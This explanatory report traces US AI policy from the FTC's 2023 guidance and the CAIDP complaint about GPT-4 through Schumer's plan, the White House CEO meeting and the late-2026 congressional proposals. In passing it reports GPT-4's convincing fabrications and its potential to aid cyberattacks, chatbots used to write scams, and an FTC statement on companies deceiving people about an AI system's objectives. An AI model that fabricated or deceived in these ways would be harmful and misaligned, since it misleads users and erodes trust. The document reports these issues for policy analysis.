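The third question would matter most to the retailer, whose supplier built the model. The other three concern ordinary advertising law. Atleson wrote that "this message is not new" and referred readers to earlier FTC guidance that told companies not to overpromise. He mentioned chatbots only in passing, along with toys and cars. The law had not changed, though the excitement over ChatGPT probably made the reminder more timely.

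### The warning about tools that deceive

On 20 March, FTC staff published a second post, *Chatbots, deepfakes, and voice clones*. It moved from the subject of the February post, which staff called "the fake AI problem", in which sellers lie about the AI in their products, to "the AI fake problem", in which people use working AI to deceive others. Swindlers could use chatbots to write fake reviews and targeted scam emails, or use cloned voices for extortion.

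The new post was aimed at companies that supply tools used for fraud. Prosecuting the swindlers who use them would be legally straightforward, though harder in practice. Staff wrote that Section 5 could apply to anyone who makes, sells or uses a tool that is "effectively designed to deceive", even if deception is not its intended or only purpose. They advised developers to consider foreseeable misuse at the design stage, to ask whether the risks were too high to sell the product at all, and, if they went ahead, to build in protections that customers could not easily remove. Staff also wrote that warning customers against misuse was "hardly sufficient" and that developers should not rely on detecting fakes after release, because fraudsters would often have moved on by then.

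This is much closer to a duty of care for AI developers than anything in the February post, but it is also harder to apply. A program made only to clone voices without the speaker's consent might well count as effectively designed to deceive. But a general chatbot uses the same ability to write a fraudulent email as it does to write a thank-you note, and staff did not say how to classify it.

Neither post had the force of law, because both gave the views of FTC staff and the commissioners had not adopted either as a rule. If the FTC sued a company that had ignored the posts, it would have to prove a violation of Section 5, and a judge would not have to accept the staff's reading of that section. The posts were still useful to lawyers because they showed what the staff who open investigations were looking for.

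### The complaint about GPT-4

Ten days later, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), whose chair Merve Hickok had testified to the House that month, tried to get the FTC to act on this guidance. Its 46-page complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), called GPT-4 "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety" and argued that the model's commercial release violated Section 5.

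Much of the evidence came from OpenAI. In documents published with GPT-4, the company had reported that the model could reproduce demeaning stereotypes about marginalised groups and lower the cost of some steps in a cyberattack. It also said that GPT-4's made-up facts were often more convincing than those of earlier models. CAIDP argued that OpenAI had therefore released the model knowing the risks. The company had also given few details of how it built GPT-4, which made the model hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI required some businesses using its models to show their customers a disclaimer, but CAIDP quoted the March post's line that warnings were not enough.

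CAIDP asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI, halt further commercial deployment of its GPT models, and require independent assessment before any future release. It also asked the commission to make OpenAI follow the FTC's AI guidance, which would have made staff advice binding on one company. *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* (Meyer, 2023) reported that European consumer advocates were pressing their own authorities to act at the same time.

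CAIDP's complaint was stronger as a list of risks than as a legal case. Deception was difficult to show because OpenAI had said publicly that its product made things up. CAIDP argued instead that the model's false outputs were themselves deception, but the usual test concerns what a company leads consumers to believe about its product.

Unfairness was the better argument, because a company can disclose a danger and still cause an injury that people cannot avoid. The victim of a scam email written by GPT-4, for example, would not have seen OpenAI's warnings. But the complaint focused more on what GPT-4 might do than on injuries it had caused, and did little to weigh those harms against the model's benefits. It also relied on international AI principles that the United States had endorsed. The FTC may treat established public policies as evidence of unfairness, but the statute does not let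 it use them as the main basis for a finding.

The FTC did not halt GPT-4. In July 2023, the *Washington Post* reported that the commission was investigating OpenAI and had sent it a 20-page demand for records. The demand covered false statements about real people and a security lapse that had exposed some users' data. It overlapped with CAIDP's concerns, though the FTC did not say that CAIDP's complaint had prompted it. When the Biden administration ended in January 2025, the inquiry had not led to a public case against the company.

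### Which warnings the FTC enforced

In September 2024 the FTC followed up on its February 2023 warning by announcing five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. Three others involved businesses that allegedly promised customers easy income from AI-powered online shops.

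The FTC continued to pursue such cases after the change of president. The law firm Benesch (2025) cited 2025 actions against Click Profit, over its promises of passive income, and Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado had claimed the tool was 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that it was 53% accurate on general text. The commission resolved another case, against Growth Cave, in January 2026. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) described action against deceptive AI claims as something that had continued while the agency went through substantial changes.

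The March warning fared worse. The fifth case in the 2024 group was against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant could generate customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the tool produced detailed reviews with specifics the user had never supplied, so subscribers could post fakes that would mislead shoppers. It did not accuse Rytr of lying about its product. In Benesch's summary, the FTC's theory was that facilitating deceptive content itself broke the law. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering the feature.

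Two of the five commissioners, both Republicans, had voted against the Rytr case. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, objected to condemning a tool because someone might use it for fraud. President Trump made Ferguson chairman in January 2025. Under the AI Action Plan released that July, the FTC was to reconsider orders that "unduly burden AI innovation", as the law firm BCLP recounted. In December 2025 the commission set the Rytr order aside, saying the complaint had not shown a violation of Section 5.

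Rytr was a fairly favourable test of the March theory, because the company had built a feature for writing reviews. If the commission would not treat that feature as unlawful, it was unlikely to hold the maker of a general chatbot responsible for its customers' scams. Congress did not amend Section 5 between the two decisions, but the commission's membership changed, and the later commissioners read the law differently.

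On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. According to the law firm BCLP, the commission's position is that a company violates Section 5 of the FTC Act if it deceives consumers about an AI system's objectives.

By then the FTC had taken down both of the 2023 posts. Engadget's *The FTC has removed all business blog posts from the Biden administration* reported in March 2025 that the agency's business blog had no posts from between 21 December 2020 and 7 March 2025. The FTC had removed more than 300 posts. The article did not list the two AI warnings, but both had appeared on that blog during the missing period. Their removal did not change companies' legal obligations, though one FTC insider complained that the agency was erasing its account of what it expected from industry. Full copies of both remain on the website of the European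 American Chamber of Commerce in New York.

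## How did the issue reach Senate leaders and the White House by May 2023?

President Biden discussed AI with his science advisers on 4 April 2023. Nine days later Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, announced a plan to regulate it. Earlier proposals, such as Lieu's for an AI agency, had come from members of Congress with little power to bring them to a vote. Schumer largely controlled which bills reached the Senate floor, and Biden could give orders to federal agencies.

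That spring, an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI systems and China's draft rules on generative AI had added to the pressure. Schumer cited the Chinese rules, but neither he nor the White House mentioned the letter when announcing their plans.

### The pause letter and China's draft rules

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. It asked all AI labs to stop training, for at least six months, any system more powerful than GPT-4, which had been released eight days earlier. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, signed on 29 March along with hundreds of others, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), a notice from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

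The signatories thought labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. They quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and said that point had come. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check compliance. Work on less powerful AI could continue.

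The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose one if the labs did not agree quickly. Verifying a pause requires knowing who is training what. The signatories also asked governments to track large pools of computing power, which is similar to what Jason Matheny of RAND had suggested to the Senate that month. Their other requests included new AI regulators, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They wanted the new rules to require that systems be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but did not explain how a developer could show this.

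Six months later, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, credited it with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" (*As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation*, 2023). The letter certainly drew attention, but two weeks before its date, Nancy Mace had asked a House witness whether AI could endanger humanity's existence.

China's internet regulator published its draft rules on 11 April. Companies would have to submit a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public, and they would be responsible for their systems' output, which would have to reflect "core socialist values". American politicians could cite the draft as a reason to act quickly, but hardly as a model, because it combined a safety check with political censorship.

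### Biden's remarks and the Commerce Department's questions

Biden's public remarks on 4 April lasted less than three minutes. In Roll Call's transcript, *Joe Biden Meets With Science and Technology Advisors* (2023), he said AI could help with disease and climate change but also posed risks to society, the economy and national security. He said companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe "before making them public". He compared AI with social media, which he said had harmed young people's mental health without safeguards in place.

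Biden repeated his State of the Union request that Congress pass a privacy law to limit the personal data companies collect, ban advertising targeted at children and make companies put health and safety first. He did not ask for an AI law. His main reference to existing AI policy was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which predated ChatGPT.

The meeting was probably more a response to events. Miller (2023), in *Biden says tech companies must ensure AI products are safe for individuals*, reported that ChatGPT had made AI a prominent topic of public debate and started a race among technology companies. Italy had temporarily blocked the chatbot the week before over data privacy. When a reporter asked Biden whether AI was dangerous, he answered, "It remains to be seen. Could be."

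On 11 April the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, asked the public for ideas on AI accountability and how to ensure that AI systems work as claimed and do no harm (NTIA, 2023). Its notice in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, concentrated on assessments and audits. The agency noted that people use both words loosely, but an assessment is often an organisation's review of its own system, while an audit is often an outsider's check against an accepted benchmark.

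Audits also differ in how much the auditor can see. Someone auditing a hiring tool without the company's help could submit invented applications and compare the scores. With the company's cooperation, the auditor could also examine the model and how the company built it. This is more informative, but a company may not want to give that access. NTIA asked how accountability measures might hide risks, which is a sensible worry if companies choose and pay their own auditors.

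The agency had started this work before the pause letter, and its footnotes show that staff consulted sources as early as 19 January. Many of its examples involved older kinds of AI, such as New York City's requirement for bias audits of automated hiring tools, although it mentioned misinformation and deepfakes from generative models.

The notice imposed no duties. The public had sent about 1,447 written comments by the 12 June deadline, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023). In its March 2024 report, NTIA recommended that the government require independent audits of high-risk systems.

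### Schumer's April plan

Schumer announced his plan on 13 April in a Senate Democrats press release, *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*. His office called the Chinese draft "a wake-up call to the nation" and argued that the United States should not let China write the rules for the technology.

The draft was only two days old, so it can explain the urgency of the announcement better than the contents of the plan. Schumer's office wrote that he had been discussing and circulating a framework "for months now" and that he had shared his proposal with leading AI experts "over the previous weeks". If "for months now" is accurate, he began before both the draft and the pause letter.

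Schumer's plan would require companies to let independent experts review and test AI technologies before releasing or updating them, and to give users access to the results. Schumer's office called this disclosure the foundation of four guardrails, named Who, Where, How, and Protect. The first three were meant to inform users, give the government the data it needed to regulate, and reduce potential harm. Protect concerned "aligning these systems with American values" and making developers deliver on their promise to create a better world.

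The office did not explain Who, Where and How further. These terms presumably refer to who built a system and for whom, where its data came from, and how it produces its answers. The last requirement would be hard to meet because, as Suresh Venkatasubramanian had told senators in March, developers of machine learning systems may not know why a system gives a particular answer.

Mandatory outside testing would have gone well beyond existing federal policy. NIST's framework was voluntary, and the FTC had received the complaint seeking mandatory independent assessment of OpenAI's models two weeks earlier. But Schumer was proposing disclosure, and his office did not say that a bad result would stop a release. OpenAI had already launched GPT-4 despite publishing many of its weaknesses. Independent testers might have found more weaknesses or described the same ones more bluntly, but under the plan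 as announced, OpenAI could apparently still have released the model.

Several other basic questions were open:

- **Who would be covered?** The plan referred to "companies" and "AI technologies". It might have applied to the developer of a language model, to a retailer using that model to answer customers, or to both.
- **What counts as an update?** Developers change their software often. Testing every small correction would be slow, while exempting small changes would require someone to decide which ones matter.
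- **Who are the independent experts?** Schumer's office did not say who would choose or pay them, or what access they would get.
- **Who would enforce the rules?** The office described a flexible policy framework "across the federal government" but named no agency and no penalties.
- **When would there be a bill?** Schumer planned to refine the proposal "in the coming weeks" and develop comprehensive legislation with Senate committees. He gave no date.

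He invited Republicans to join the effort, and he needed their votes in both chambers. Leaving the details open may have made it easier to start negotiating with them, and it meant that nobody had to oppose anything specific yet.

### The White House meeting on 4 May

The White House invited four chief executives to meet Vice President Kamala Harris: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The invitation repeated Biden's April statement about making products safe before the public gets them, according to Reuters' *Google, Microsoft CEOs called to AI meeting at White House* (2023).

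Many senior officials attended for the government. The White House (2023) listed Harris, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, science adviser Arati Prabhakar, chief of staff Jeff Zients and national security adviser Jake Sullivan. Susan Rice and Lael Brainard, who led domestic and economic policy, also attended, as did White House counsel Stuart Delery and the presidential advisers Bruce Reed and Mike Donilon. Biden stopped by and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", as quoted in the Associated Press's *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks* (2023).

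Officials asked the companies to be more open about their systems with policymakers and the public. They also discussed how to evaluate the systems' safety and effectiveness, and how to protect them from attackers. Officials wanted the companies to follow the Blueprint and NIST's framework. The executives agreed that more safeguards were needed and committed to "continue engaging" with the administration. The official account includes no promise to test a model in a particular way or to delay one.

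Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology's Risks* reports that the executives were told companies had an "ethical, moral and legal" responsibility. The legal responsibility came from existing laws. The week before, the FTC and three other federal bodies, covering consumer finance, employment discrimination and civil rights, had said in a joint statement that they would use their current powers against AI-related harms.

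The administration also announced three measures that day, set out in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023):

- **Research money:** the National Science Foundation would spend $140 million on seven new AI research institutes, bringing the total to 25. Their subjects included climate, agriculture and cybersecurity.
- **A public test:** Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI would let thousands of people look for faults in their models at DEF CON, a hacker convention, in August.
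- **Rules for agencies:** the White House budget office would publish draft guidance on the government's own use of AI that summer.

Only the third would lead to binding rules, which would apply to federal agencies. Merve Hickok had called those rules overdue in March. The draft came out in November 2023.

The DEF CON exercise was the newest of the three ideas. The White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023) is a transcript of a briefing held the evening before the meeting. In it, a senior official described the exercise as the first public assessment of several large language models. Testers would report faults for the companies to fix. A reporter asked whether the exercise would continue as the models changed or was just a "one-shot snapshot". The official called it "an important first step" and did not promise another exercise.

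All four outside guests ran companies that AI rules would affect, and no independent researchers, unions or civil rights groups were on the list. At the briefing, another reporter, Cat Zakrzewski, asked whether the administration trusted these companies to check their own products, given the history of social media. The official replied that everyone would need to act responsibly with the new technology, and that the meeting was a chance to discuss how companies would keep their pledges.

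Starting with these four companies was practical because they could change how they released their next models without waiting for Congress. Officials also said they were in constant contact with nonprofits and academics. But the companies got a meeting, closed to the press, with the vice president and much of the senior White House staff.

When asked whether the meeting would lead to a push for legislation, the official pointed to Biden's existing calls for Congress to hold technology companies accountable. The official stressed that the administration had been working on AI since "long before" the latest generative products, but believed this was the first meeting with these chief executives.

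### What the two efforts produced

In June 2023 Schumer replaced the four guardrails with the SAFE Innovation Framework, a broader set of aims covering security, accountability, democratic foundations, explainability and innovation. He then held nine private "AI Insight Forums" where senators heard from executives, researchers and advocates. The resulting roadmap, published in May 2024, called for large increases in research funding. It also called for committees to work out when a requirement for testing before release would be justified, although Schumer had announced such a requirement 13 months earlier.

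In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) attribute part of this failure to the closed meetings, which they had objected to in a June 2023 letter to Schumer. They argue that executives got extraordinary access while the public learned too little to see why laws were necessary. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI and personal data then stalled despite bipartisan support.

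Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. The secrecy made it harder to check what companies told senators, but it is less clear that secrecy caused the bills to fail. Senate committees also held public AI hearings in 2023, including one in May where Altman testified, and the bills still needed Republican votes.

The White House moved faster because it did not need those votes. CSET's *Summer of AI Action* (2023), a timeline from a Georgetown University research centre, covers the May meeting and several more announcements through August. In July, seven companies, including all four from the meeting, voluntarily committed to test their systems internally and externally before release, share information about risks and develop ways to label AI-generated content. These commitments were more specific than anything agreed in May, though breaking one would not automatically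 have been illegal.

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 did bind some companies. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the most powerful models to notify the government about their training and share the results of safety tests with it. Schumer had wanted users to see the results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

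### Federal legislation in late 2026

Congress still has not passed a general AI law. In March 2026 the Trump White House gave lawmakers a blueprint for one, but by August no federal framework had made it out of committee, according to The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026). In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and Trump as still opposed to regulation.

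Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, covered three Senate AI proposals that September. Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted a way to shut down dangerous systems. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had a safety bill. No vote had been scheduled on any of them.

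The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. Hickok and Rotenberg cite an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. AI then became an issue in the contest to lead the new Senate majority. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He asked for a plan on the first day and suggested a select committee on AI. He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves.

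Van Hollen replied with a plan that would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make them liable for the harm their products cause (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The evaluation requirement closely resembles what Schumer proposed in April 2023. Van Hollen also wants a joint congressional committee.

Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still in committee in December. In the House, Don Beyer, George Whitesides of California and the Republican Nathaniel Moran were starting a caucus on AI safety. Thomas Massie, a departing Kentucky Republican, doubted Congress would ever regulate companies whose money helps elect its members.
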